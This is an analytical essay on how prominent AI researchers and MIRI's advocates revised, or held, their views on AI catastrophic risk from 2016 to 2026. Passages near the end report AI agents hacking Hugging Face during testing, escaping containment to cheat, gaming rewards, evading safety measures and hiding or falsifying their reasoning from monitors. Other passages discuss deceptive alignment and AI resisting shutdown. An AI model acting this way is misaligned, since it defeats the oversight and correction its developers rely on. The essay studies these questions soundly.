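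The revision is evidence against the danger only to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is imaginary than if it is real. Suppose that 60% of fields with a real problem would replace their main argument within ten years, and 80% of fields with an imaginary one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should then lower it to about 16% on learning that the field has replaced its main argument. The quality of the new arguments could easily outweigh this modest change.

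## Deep learning researchers who changed their minds about risk, and those who did not

Most of the people who rewrote the arguments for AI risk between 2018 and 2022 were already worried about it. Most of the researchers who had made deep learning work were not, or said little about it in public. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could talk to, and in March 2023 it released the more capable GPT-4. Within months, some leading researchers announced that they had changed their minds about the danger, while others who had used the same models were still not worried.

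### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton doubted that people could control advanced AI long before he became famous for saying so. In a conversation at the Royal Society in London, reported in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he said that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and had no hope of a good outcome, because political systems would use it to terrorise people. Nick Bostrom asked why he did the research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he replied that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said that a baby can control its mother, but only because of biological hardwiring.

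By 2023, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of when AI would become smarter than people had changed much more than his doubts about AI. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reported that when he left Google that May, aged 75, he said he had thought such AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but obviously no longer thought so.

Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long thought computer models less powerful than the human brain. He had expected AI to become smarter as researchers made it more like a brain, but he came to think that digital networks had an advantage no brain could match. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) explained that a person's knowledge dies with their brain, and that teaching it to someone else is slow and painful. But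 developers can run thousands of identical copies of a digital network on different data, and the copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

Suppose two copies of a neural network read different documents. Training on medical papers would raise a certain weight in the first copy by 0.04, and training on court judgments would lower the same weight in the second by 0.02. Both copies then raise the weight by the average, 0.01, and average the changes to every other weight in the same way, so each learns something from documents that only the other has read. People have to share what they learn through language, which is far slower. Yoshua Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gives the rate of speech as 39 bits per second. At that speed, reading out a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take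 about 13,000 years.

Hinton's argument about sharing knowledge depends only partly on deep learning. Averaging weights works only for neural networks, but a programmer could also have copied a new rule from one copy of MYCIN to all the others. In 2014, Bostrom had listed easy copying and shared memories among the advantages of digital minds. Deep learning contributed by producing networks that had learned something worth sharing. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* gives both of Hinton's reasons together: the rapid progress of language models and their ability to share what they learn.

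Both reasons were new evidence about how capable AI would become and how soon, but neither shows that an AI would want to harm anyone. For that part of the argument, Hinton used much the same reasoning as Steve Omohundro had in 2007. According to Brown, Hinton said that an AI able to choose its own subgoals would quickly realise that getting more control helps with almost any other goal.

In 2024 Hinton said his own impression was that the chance of an existential catastrophe was above 50%, but that he usually said 10% to 20% to allow for the opinions of other people he knew. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, a plan based on the exception he had mentioned in 2015. By June 2026 he believed that AI models were already conscious, as he told Kantrowitz in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (2026). If he is right, that affects how people should treat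 AI, but an AI system can be dangerous without being conscious.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. His change of mind is easier to check than Hinton's because he explained his reasoning before and after it.

In January 2016, Knight (2016) asked Yoshua Bengio, in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, about AI that improves itself until people can't control it. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio replied, explaining that learning systems improve very slowly, in specialised ways, and from millions of examples. He therefore took the way deep learning worked as a reason not to fear a takeover. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

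In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of superhuman AI. He recalled in August 2023 that he had understood Russell's arguments intellectually but had not changed course. He had thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it.

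When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had been trying to add to deep learning for years. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mainly with more computing power and more or better data, without any fundamentally new principle. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

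Bengio's accounts of his earlier dates differ slightly. In the essay he gave them as "decades to centuries", but *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, gives them as 20 to 100 years. The discrepancy shows why a statement from 2016 is better evidence of what someone believed then than that person's memory of it.

Was his new worry about deep learning, or only about speed? A formula from his FAQ helps to separate the two:

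chance of catastrophe = *A* × (1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*)

*A* is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *B* is the chance that somebody will then deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal. *C* is the chance that somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *D* is the chance that existing defences will be enough. Suppose *B* is 50%, *C* is 40% and *D* is 80%. If *B* and *C* are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 70%. If *A* is 10%, the chance of catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.4%. If *A* rises to 50%, the chance is 7%. The risk is five times higher because superhuman AI is more likely to arrive within the decade, even though the AI itself is no more dangerous.

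Much of Bengio's change was of this kind, but some of it was about the technology. He had come to think that advanced AI would probably be a large neural network, which removed his reason for leaving safety until later. He also noticed how cheaply people could retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes, or turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable. Researchers at MIRI had been saying this for years, so part of his change of mind came from reading old arguments he had set aside.

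Bengio attributed the delay to how painful it was to think that his life's work might be destructive. He wrote that researchers want to see themselves as doing good, so they find comfort in reassuring arguments. He was harsher in October 2026, when he wrote in the online publication Transformer that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

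Motivated reasoning could explain why Bengio did so little about Russell's arguments in 2019, but that wouldn't make those arguments right. Emotions can also make people more worried about AI. Bengio wrote in 2023 that his 20-month-old grandchild was very much on his mind, and he accepted that biases were probably still affecting his judgement. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to make AI safe, so he no longer has a professional reason to play down the danger and may have one to emphasise it.

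In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his own research. LawZero is developing what it calls a "Scientist AI", which makes predictions and has no goals of its own in the world. If another company's AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates whether it would cause harm and can block it. LawZero argues that deception is extremely unlikely in such a system because its training penalises inaccurate predictions, and that making the system more accurate therefore also makes it safer.

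This resembles the unworldly scholar that Pat Hayes described to Alexander Kruel, and it faces Gwern Branwen's objection that people will prefer agents. Bengio's answer is to let people have agents but have a trustworthy system check them. That works only if the system can interpret the agents' plans well enough to detect harm in them and companies choose to use it.

By September Bengio was telling the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed something like nuclear arms controls, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In October he urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He can consistently be more optimistic about the science and still worry about the outcome. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a technical solution exists and a 50% chance that companies would adopt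 it in time, which gives it a 10% chance of working in practice. If promising research raises the first number to 60% but a faster race cuts the second to 15%, the overall chance falls to 9%, so this person is slightly more worried overall despite being much more optimistic about the science.

### Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, never worked on deep learning, but his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* inspired many people to study AI. He thought that a mind depends on intricate loops in which a system represents itself, and that machines would take a very long time to achieve anything similar. In the book he predicted that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

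In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter wrote in The Economist that OpenAI's GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. Asked when someone had carried the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date in 2016. A year later, in an interview with Amy Jo Kim (*Doug Hofstadter*), he said his beliefs were collapsing. He had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and had thought of AI as the attempt to make rigid machines behave fluidly. He had expected this to take hundreds of years. Now he thought AI might eclipse people in perhaps five years, or perhaps twenty, which terrified him.

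Of the well-known people who changed their minds, Hofstadter gave the reason most closely tied to deep learning. He had thought that deep thinking needed loops, so he was amazed that so much could come from a network in which signals travel only from input to output. (A language model does have one loop, since it reads each word it has written before choosing the next.) He concluded that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had believed. Hand-written AI that worked equally well would probably have surprised him just as much, but he would have drawn a different conclusion about minds from it.

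However, Hofstadter offered hardly any argument that AI would attack people or escape their control. He said only that AI might conceivably destroy humanity, and that otherwise it would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Much of his distress was about human beings ceasing to matter. He also still thought that people trusted chatbots too much. The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023) quotes him as writing that it was "a deep mistake" to treat them as perfectly reliable authorities about the world.

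His public change was also less sudden than it looked. At a meeting with Google engineers in 2014, he told them he was terrified by their progress because he feared that creativity might be easy to mechanise. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was in the room and spoke with him about it, described the scene in a 2019 book. His articles alone would make him look like a confident sceptic until 2023.

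Mitchell had been Hofstadter's doctoral student, and together they had developed Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles. She shared many of his ideas about minds and had heard his fears about AI, but she did not come to share those fears. In her 2019 New York Times essay *We Shouldn’t be Scared by ‘Superintelligent A.I.’*, she argued that they came from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". People imagine a machine that can work out how to end climate change but doesn't understand that nobody wants it to do so by killing everyone. She thought that real intelligence could not exist without common sense and values. In June 2023 she and LeCun argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto about whether AI was an existential threat.

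Mitchell's argument works against the crudest version of the older concern about AI, in which a machine misunderstands its instructions, but less well against the case of a system that learned the wrong goal in training and understands that its developers would object.

### Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

In 2016 Bengio and LeCun held similar opinions on AI risk. A LessWrong discussion, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, described both as believing that advanced AI was far off but approving of research on long-term safety. It described Andrew Ng, who had led deep learning projects at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, as more dismissive. In 2015 Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

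LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook (later Meta) for several years, did not change his mind as Bengio did. In 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues partly that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He thinks people have this wish because they evolved as social animals, and that an AI won't have it unless someone builds it in. Russell objected in a 2019 exchange that a robot doesn't need this wish to resist being switched off, since even one that only fetches coffee has the same reason to resist as Omohundro's chess robot. LeCun replied that designers would have to be rather incompetent to build such a robot without a way to correct its objectives.

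His other main reason is that large language models are the wrong design. In 2023 he illustrated this with a formula for the chance that a model's answer stays correct, where *e* is the chance that each word takes the answer off course and *n* is the number of words:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 words has about one chance in 22,000. But the formula assumes that a model can never notice a mistake and go back to fix it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with an unreleased version of Claude. One wrong step ruins a proof, so language models, at least with suitable tools and guidance, can do long, exact work that the formula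 appears to rule out.

In 2022 LeCun proposed an alternative design with separate modules for perception, memory, predicting the world and choosing actions. Another module contains basic drives that the designers set and that learning cannot change. Most of the modules are neural networks, but the overall design resembles a cognitive architecture, and its designers know which module contains the goal. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop this kind of system at his own company.

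LeCun's confidence therefore depends on how people build AI. If language models are a dead end, they will never become capable enough to take over, and their successors will have goals that designers can set directly. But if language models keep improving, the safety features of his own design won't protect against them. He could answer Russell by pointing to the module in his design that holds the objective, but language models have no such module for their developers to correct.

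Ng has argued more from how current systems behave. In December 2023 he told readers of his newsletter that he had tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people were the main cause of them. GPT-4 never used the command and suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. This is a fair answer to the story about the machine with no common sense, but it is weak evidence about a system that recognises it is being tested and no evidence about one that is much more capable.

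The evidence from 2026 is less favourable to Ng and LeCun. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities. Bengio wrote in his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. These systems have no evolved urge to dominate, so the incidents count against the view that AI needs one to cause trouble. However, the incidents fall far short of extinction, and LeCun could say that they also show why people should stop building agents out of language models.

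Part of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told The New Yorker in 2015 that he would not rule out being wrong, but added, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." Bengio answered this attitude with a story about two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. They could have disagreed about this even if both had accepted the 10% estimate.

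People can also expect the same future and feel differently about it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, told The New Yorker that there was a 25% chance of AI arriving by 2030. He argued in a 2023 talk that AI would eventually succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. No evidence about neural networks would make him worry as Hinton does, because they disagree about whether the outcome is bad.

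### Critics of deep learning and builders of other systems

The psychologist Gary Marcus has worried about AI despite being a critic of deep learning. In a 2013 magazine essay he took Omohundro's argument seriously. In 2018 he published a long critique of deep learning, and in March 2022 he wrote that it was "hitting a wall". A year later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

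Marcus grew more worried about the everyday use of language models because he thought they were unreliable and that people would give them important jobs anyway. He also thought criminals would use them for propaganda and fraud. He did not believe the models were close to superintelligence, but he argued that a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious harm. He continued to think that extinction was unlikely.

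Good results do not always persuade a method's critics, who can dispute what the results mean. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the network had only learned to associate objects with words. He said that whether he had been wrong depended on whether human intelligence was the same thing, and he asked how anyone could decide.

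Ben Goertzel is still building a cognitive architecture, Hyperon, a successor to OpenCog. He expects language models to be useful parts of a general intelligence but does not think they will become one on their own. Their success did affect his forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, and in early 2024 he said it could plausibly come within three to eight years. His view of the danger did not change. In October 2025 he replied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with much the same objection he had made in 2010. He argued again that a mind's values develop along with its intelligence and its relationships, so nobody should treat advanced AI as a random pick from all possible minds.

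Goertzel's case is what one would expect if his opinion about danger never depended on the method used to build AI. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 is a harder test for him, because he had wanted people to learn from how early systems behaved, and some of them have behaved badly.

### Opinion inside the AI companies

Alignment researchers at the leading companies see more of this behaviour than almost anyone else, and for a while some grew more hopeful. In early 2026 Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety, wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. Evan Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic and lead author of the 2019 paper on learned goals, wrote in November 2025 that current models were mostly well aligned, but that developers had not yet faced the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising systems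 smarter than themselves.

Hubinger sounded more worried by September 2026, when he wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". This is compatible with his earlier statements, because methods for controlling AI systems can improve while the systems themselves improve faster. A source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader shift in how the companies think about developing more powerful models safely.

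In November, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said these models were far more capable than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

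The reasons they gave concern deep learning itself as well as its speed. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at gaming the rewards, including by evading safety measures. Companies also used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden this reasoning or written a misleading version. A program made of readable rules would have neither problem in the same form. Earlier writers had predicted something close to both problems, using the example of the boat that went round in circles for gaming rewards and Bostrom's treacherous turn for hidden reasoning.

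The report has weaknesses as evidence that people changed their minds. Two dozen sources can't show what share of several thousand employees agree, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Someone who thinks a model is unsafe to release may still put the chance of extinction at 1%. But many employees own shares in these companies and would lose money if releases stopped, so they have a reason to keep such doubts to themselves. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

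Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). If true, this may be because people worry more as they learn more. But senior employees are also more likely to have joined when AI companies were small and attracted people who already worried about AI, so they may not have changed their minds.

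### Ages, reputations and missing cases

Among the famous cases, the researchers who changed their minds tended to be older than those who did not, whereas Planck's principle would predict that older researchers hold out and younger ones convert. In mid-2023, Hofstadter was 78, Hinton 75 and Bengio 59, and all three had changed their minds. LeCun, who was 62, and Ng, who was 47, had not. The best example of an elderly holdout is Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems, who told The New Yorker at 79 that AI was "eons away". But that was in 2015, when Hinton also thought it was many decades off.

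The researchers who changed their minds look more like the senior geologists who accepted that continents move before 1966. Hinton was about to retire and said that leaving Google would let him speak freely. Bengio and Hofstadter were professors with secure posts. But LeCun, who did not change his mind, had as big a reputation and as little to fear from colleagues, so security may have made it easier for the others to voice their worry without causing it.

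These cases are also not fully independent. Bengio credits Hinton with the argument about digital networks, and Hofstadter mentioned an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be.

A bigger problem is that researchers who became more worried may get more attention than the others. Imagine 1,000 experienced AI researchers, of whom 100 become more worried after 2022, 100 become less worried and 800 don't change their views. Suppose journalists write about half of those who become more worried, a tenth of those who become less worried and one in a hundred of the rest. There will be 50 stories about researchers who became more worried, 10 about those who became less worried and 8 about those who didn't change. Someone who learned about the field from these stories would think that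 nearly three quarters of researchers had become more worried, when only a tenth had.

Including LeCun and Ng doesn't correct for this selection bias, because they are also famous and argue about the subject in public. It still leaves out people who read about ChatGPT, briefly considered the danger and kept the same opinion, as well as people who quietly became more worried. Hofstadter would have been missing too if he had never mentioned his fears to Mitchell.

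Choosing people before knowing what they will say can reduce the problem. The judges of the 2018 Turing Award picked Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks, not for their opinions about danger. Two of them became much more worried and one did not, but three people are too few to estimate the opinion of a field. The people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 would make a larger sample, but no follow-up could reach all of them; Nils Nilsson, for example, died in 2019.

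## Whether the earliest advocates of AI risk should have updated, 2022 to 2026

When GPT-4 came out, anyone could ask a fairly general AI system about right and wrong and usually get a sensible answer. The system also usually did what people meant, even when they worded their requests badly. Some people thought this should reassure Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had warned for years about machines with badly specified goals. The three did not find it very reassuring, and people still argue about whether they should have.

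### Understanding, judging and caring

Much of the argument was about "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay Yudkowsky published in 2007. In it, a man whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The man also wanted her alive and unhurt, but he hadn't said so. Critics pointed out that language models do not make this kind of mistake. MIRI's staff answered that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care.

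Matthew Barnett, a contributor to LessWrong, thought this exchange missed a distinction. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he separated understanding human values from giving people a judgement of outcomes that they can read and use. An AI whose job is to rescue the mother understands the relevant values if it can predict that her son would rather have her carried out than thrown out, but it might keep this to itself or lie about it. It also gives him a usable judgement if he can ask it to rank the possible rescues and get a reliable answer. It cares about those values only if they determine what it does.

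Barnett argued that MIRI should now expect alignment to be easier. MIRI had treated the value specification problem (scoring outcomes as people would) as a major reason why alignment was hard. Barnett thought this problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI had suggested, because GPT-4 could already judge outcomes described in text nearly as well as an average person, and anyone could read its judgements. He accepted that MIRI had never expected AI to lack understanding, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

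He thought average human judgement was a fair standard. Yudkowsky's essay was about capturing the judgements of the man in it, not those of an ideal moral philosopher. Yudkowsky had also since written that he was not asking for perfection, only for an AI that would not kill literally everyone.

But asking an AI for its judgement is safer than building another AI to maximise that judgement. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly gives top marks to one disastrous plan in every 10,000. Someone who asks it about ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering one of these mistakes. A powerful AI that searches a million plans for the highest score will encounter about 100. Barnett described the problem as finding a function that a machine can safely optimise, which is harder than finding one that people can usefully consult. GPT-4 came much closer to being the second kind of function than the first. Barnett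 acknowledged that nobody had completely solved the problem, and his conclusion that it was easier than MIRI had portrayed it does not require a complete solution.

### What MIRI had written

Barnett's quotations show that MIRI did treat specifying values as hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". One page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment, listed the complexity of human values as a central difficulty. According to another page, as of 2017 every formal proposal for getting an AI to work out people's true values had failed immediately.

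In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated AI risk with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In his version, the broom maximises a score that Mickey has programmed, and the first difficulty is that the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about. Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure that the AI pursues the result. That he named both tasks is evidence against the claim that MIRI only ever worried about making an AI care about those values.

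Barnett also quotes a passage from MIRI's technical agenda that is more favourable to MIRI. Its researchers wrote that people must build an AI to pursue human intentions, because the ability to work them out would not be enough. They thought nobody could plausibly write out those intentions in full, but that an AI might learn them from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats. They were right about the method, but they presented it as an open research problem. Language models later learned a great deal about human values from text that nobody had written for that purpose.

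MIRI's supporters often summarise its position with the title of an essay by Bensinger, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Barnett points out that the genie in that essay does care about the goal its programmers gave it, and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care that they meant something else. Bensinger considered the obvious remedy of telling the AI to adopt better values once it was intelligent enough to understand them. He objected that programmers would have to put that instruction into code, and that there was "no ghost in the machine" to know what they meant by it.

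People can now give a language model that instruction in English, and it will respond to roughly what they meant, so the obstacle Bensinger described has largely gone. His essay is still relevant to goals that an AI acquires in training, because a model may also understand that its developers wanted something different from what they rewarded.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. This answers the critics who said MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people, but Barnett had explicitly said he was not one of them. Yudkowsky also added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" to correct how people were reading it. A LessWrong user who later reviewed Barnett's essay complained that Yudkowsky was now saying the genie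 story was only about how much information it takes to describe human values. The user thought it was plainly a parable about AI as well.

Soares conceded that one possible reason for worry, that an AI might have had very little exposure to humanity, does not apply to language models. But he did not particularly recall anyone relying on this reason. As he remembered it, people had said that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value. He has long held that most of the problem is getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a smaller part.

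Bensinger conceded more, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans in general science, and that this was "an update to some of our models of AI". Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised another user's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

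If that remark had been right, nobody could have used an AI's grasp of language to help with alignment, because an AI that understood English would already have been almost able to take over. According to one reviewer of Barnett's essay, the old view was that a superintelligence could put human values into a convenient form but would kill everyone before they could use it. GPT-4 then did this approximately, without being able to kill everyone. This should have made the early advocates at least a little more hopeful, because it gave researchers a tool and time to use it, neither of which their plans had included. Bensinger called it an update about AI but did not say how much easier he thought it made alignment.

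The argument about caring was harder to settle. A critic of Yudkowsky asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not have them. The question is fair, because GPT-4 would give the same answers in most conversations either way. But neither side had a way to measure caring, so neither GPT-4's good behaviour nor MIRI's arguments could show whether it cares.

A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his wording, and restated his main point. He said that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would then pursue rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. He already considered them general AIs, so he thought the older concern was misguided, at least about the models of the time.

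### Belrose and Pope's argument from training

The machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that deep learning gives developers unusually good control over AI. In late 2023, their essay *AI is easy to control* put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 1%. Belrose had already set out the main argument that September in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), which compared training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot observe or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments. Even so, most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well. AI developers, however, can read every weight in a network and use backpropagation to adjust them all towards better behaviour.

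Belrose thought it almost impossible for a network to fool this process. If a network were secretly planning to kill its developers, training would probably weaken the plan, because training favours simple solutions that perform well and the plan would not help the network earn better feedback. She also took encouragement from the human reward system, which is simple enough for genes to encode yet reliably gives people empathy and parental instincts. Developers already train AI with much more sophisticated rewards.

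This argument works well for a plan that contributes nothing to the network's score, but less well for the deceptive alignment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A deceptively aligned network behaves well to protect another goal, so that goal is part of the reason it scores highly. Pope answered that training favours short computations, and that a network that first works out why it should pretend to be good needs a longer computation than one that is simply disposed to behave well.

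Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, said he had only skimmed Belrose and Pope's essay. He replied that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding them, and that a better understanding would probably show people how to make AI more capable before it showed them how to align it. He was also unimpressed by their evidence from well-behaved models. He wrote that someone could breed squirrels to reproduce and observe that none of them invents birth control, but would learn little from this about what the squirrels would do if they became much smarter. He also repeated that an AI's knowledge of what people want had never been in dispute.

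Pope objected that Soares had misread him and Belrose. He said developers can use a network's weights to train it without understanding how it works, just as they can run backpropagation without knowing what any neuron does. He and Belrose had also argued that AI would know human values and could easily adopt them as a basis for its own decisions, so it would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. This is a claim about what AI would care about, so Soares's usual distinction between knowing and caring does not refute it.

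Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like a brain, tried to separate the facts from the inferences in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Researchers might need decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana", whereas aeroplane designers could explain far sooner why a plane tends to pitch left at unusually low air pressure. But developers can view and adjust all the weights in a language model, and nobody can do anything similar to a mouse's brain. Byrnes thought neither fact alone was enough to justify optimism or pessimism.

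He also thought that Belrose and Pope's argument applied only if people built advanced AI much as they build today's language models. A person can have a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process removing it, and a brain-like AI might keep one in the same way. Belrose disagreed, saying that the argument covered any system that developers align by adjusting its internals directly.

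Some of the resulting uncertainty is about how long today's methods will last. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applied a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has:

chance of an equally important new method within *t* years = *t* ÷ (*t* + years since the last one)

Language models based on the transformer were nine years old, so Scott Alexander estimated a 25% chance (3 ÷ 12) of an equally big advance within three years. He was answering people who think dangerous AI is a distant problem because it requires a new method. But his estimate also limits how much anyone can infer about dangerous AI from the behaviour of language models, whether that behaviour is reassuring or alarming.

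Byrnes was also pessimistic because people might not use a technical solution even if it was easy. Someone who desperately wants to win a war or make money has a reason to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Belrose and Pope's argument about training does not address this problem. If they are right, the problem is worse in one respect, because a method that lets careful developers choose an AI's goals also lets reckless developers choose them.

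### Collier's review

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Clara Collier, who takes AI risk seriously herself, reviewed the book in Asterisk magazine. Her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), accused Yudkowsky and Soares of being "persistently unable to update their priors". She complained that Yudkowsky had imagined hand-coded systems in 2008, and that the new book was about neural networks but reached the same conclusions.

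Collier anticipated the reply that superintelligence is dangerous however people build it. She asked why, in that case, the book emphasizes one way of building it so heavily. Its second chapter stresses that people grow modern AI rather than craft it, and treats this as a reason to expect strange values that nobody chose. But Yudkowsky had expected much the same result in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AI. As Collier remembered it, he argued then that an AI's values would change drastically while it rapidly improved itself.

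Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disputed this history in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). As he remembered it, the old argument was that people didn't know how to write down the right values, or how to write a process that would arrive at them. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter supports him, since its smile-maximising machine gets the wrong goal from training. Collier is partly right too, because Yudkowsky insists in the same chapter that an AI must keep its goal unchanged while rewriting itself many times.

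Harms also quoted Yudkowsky's recent explanation of why the book puts little emphasis on his old thesis that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky said that current technology is too crude to produce an AI that only narrowly misses those values. In 2009 he had worried about an AI with every human value except boredom. Now he expected an AI whose goals would roughly match what people wanted in situations like those in training, but whose ideal outcome in other situations would be very different from what they had hoped for. He revised part of his argument in response to deep learning, but replaced one reason for expecting disaster with another, which is the pattern Collier was complaining about.

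Duncan Sabien, another MIRI employee, gave a fuller defence on the EA Forum in late 2025, while stressing that he could not speak for Yudkowsky. He said MIRI's view had never depended on whether AI was built with symbolic methods or deep learning. Yudkowsky had guessed which methods would work, and some of his guesses were wrong, but Sabien said the danger came from building something extremely capable whose goals nobody could determine. He argued that alignment would be hard even if people built AI from parts they thoroughly understood, and that deep learning had made it harder. He compared Yudkowsky to someone watching a person play Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human. The spectator can be confident that Stockfish will win without being able to predict the moves.

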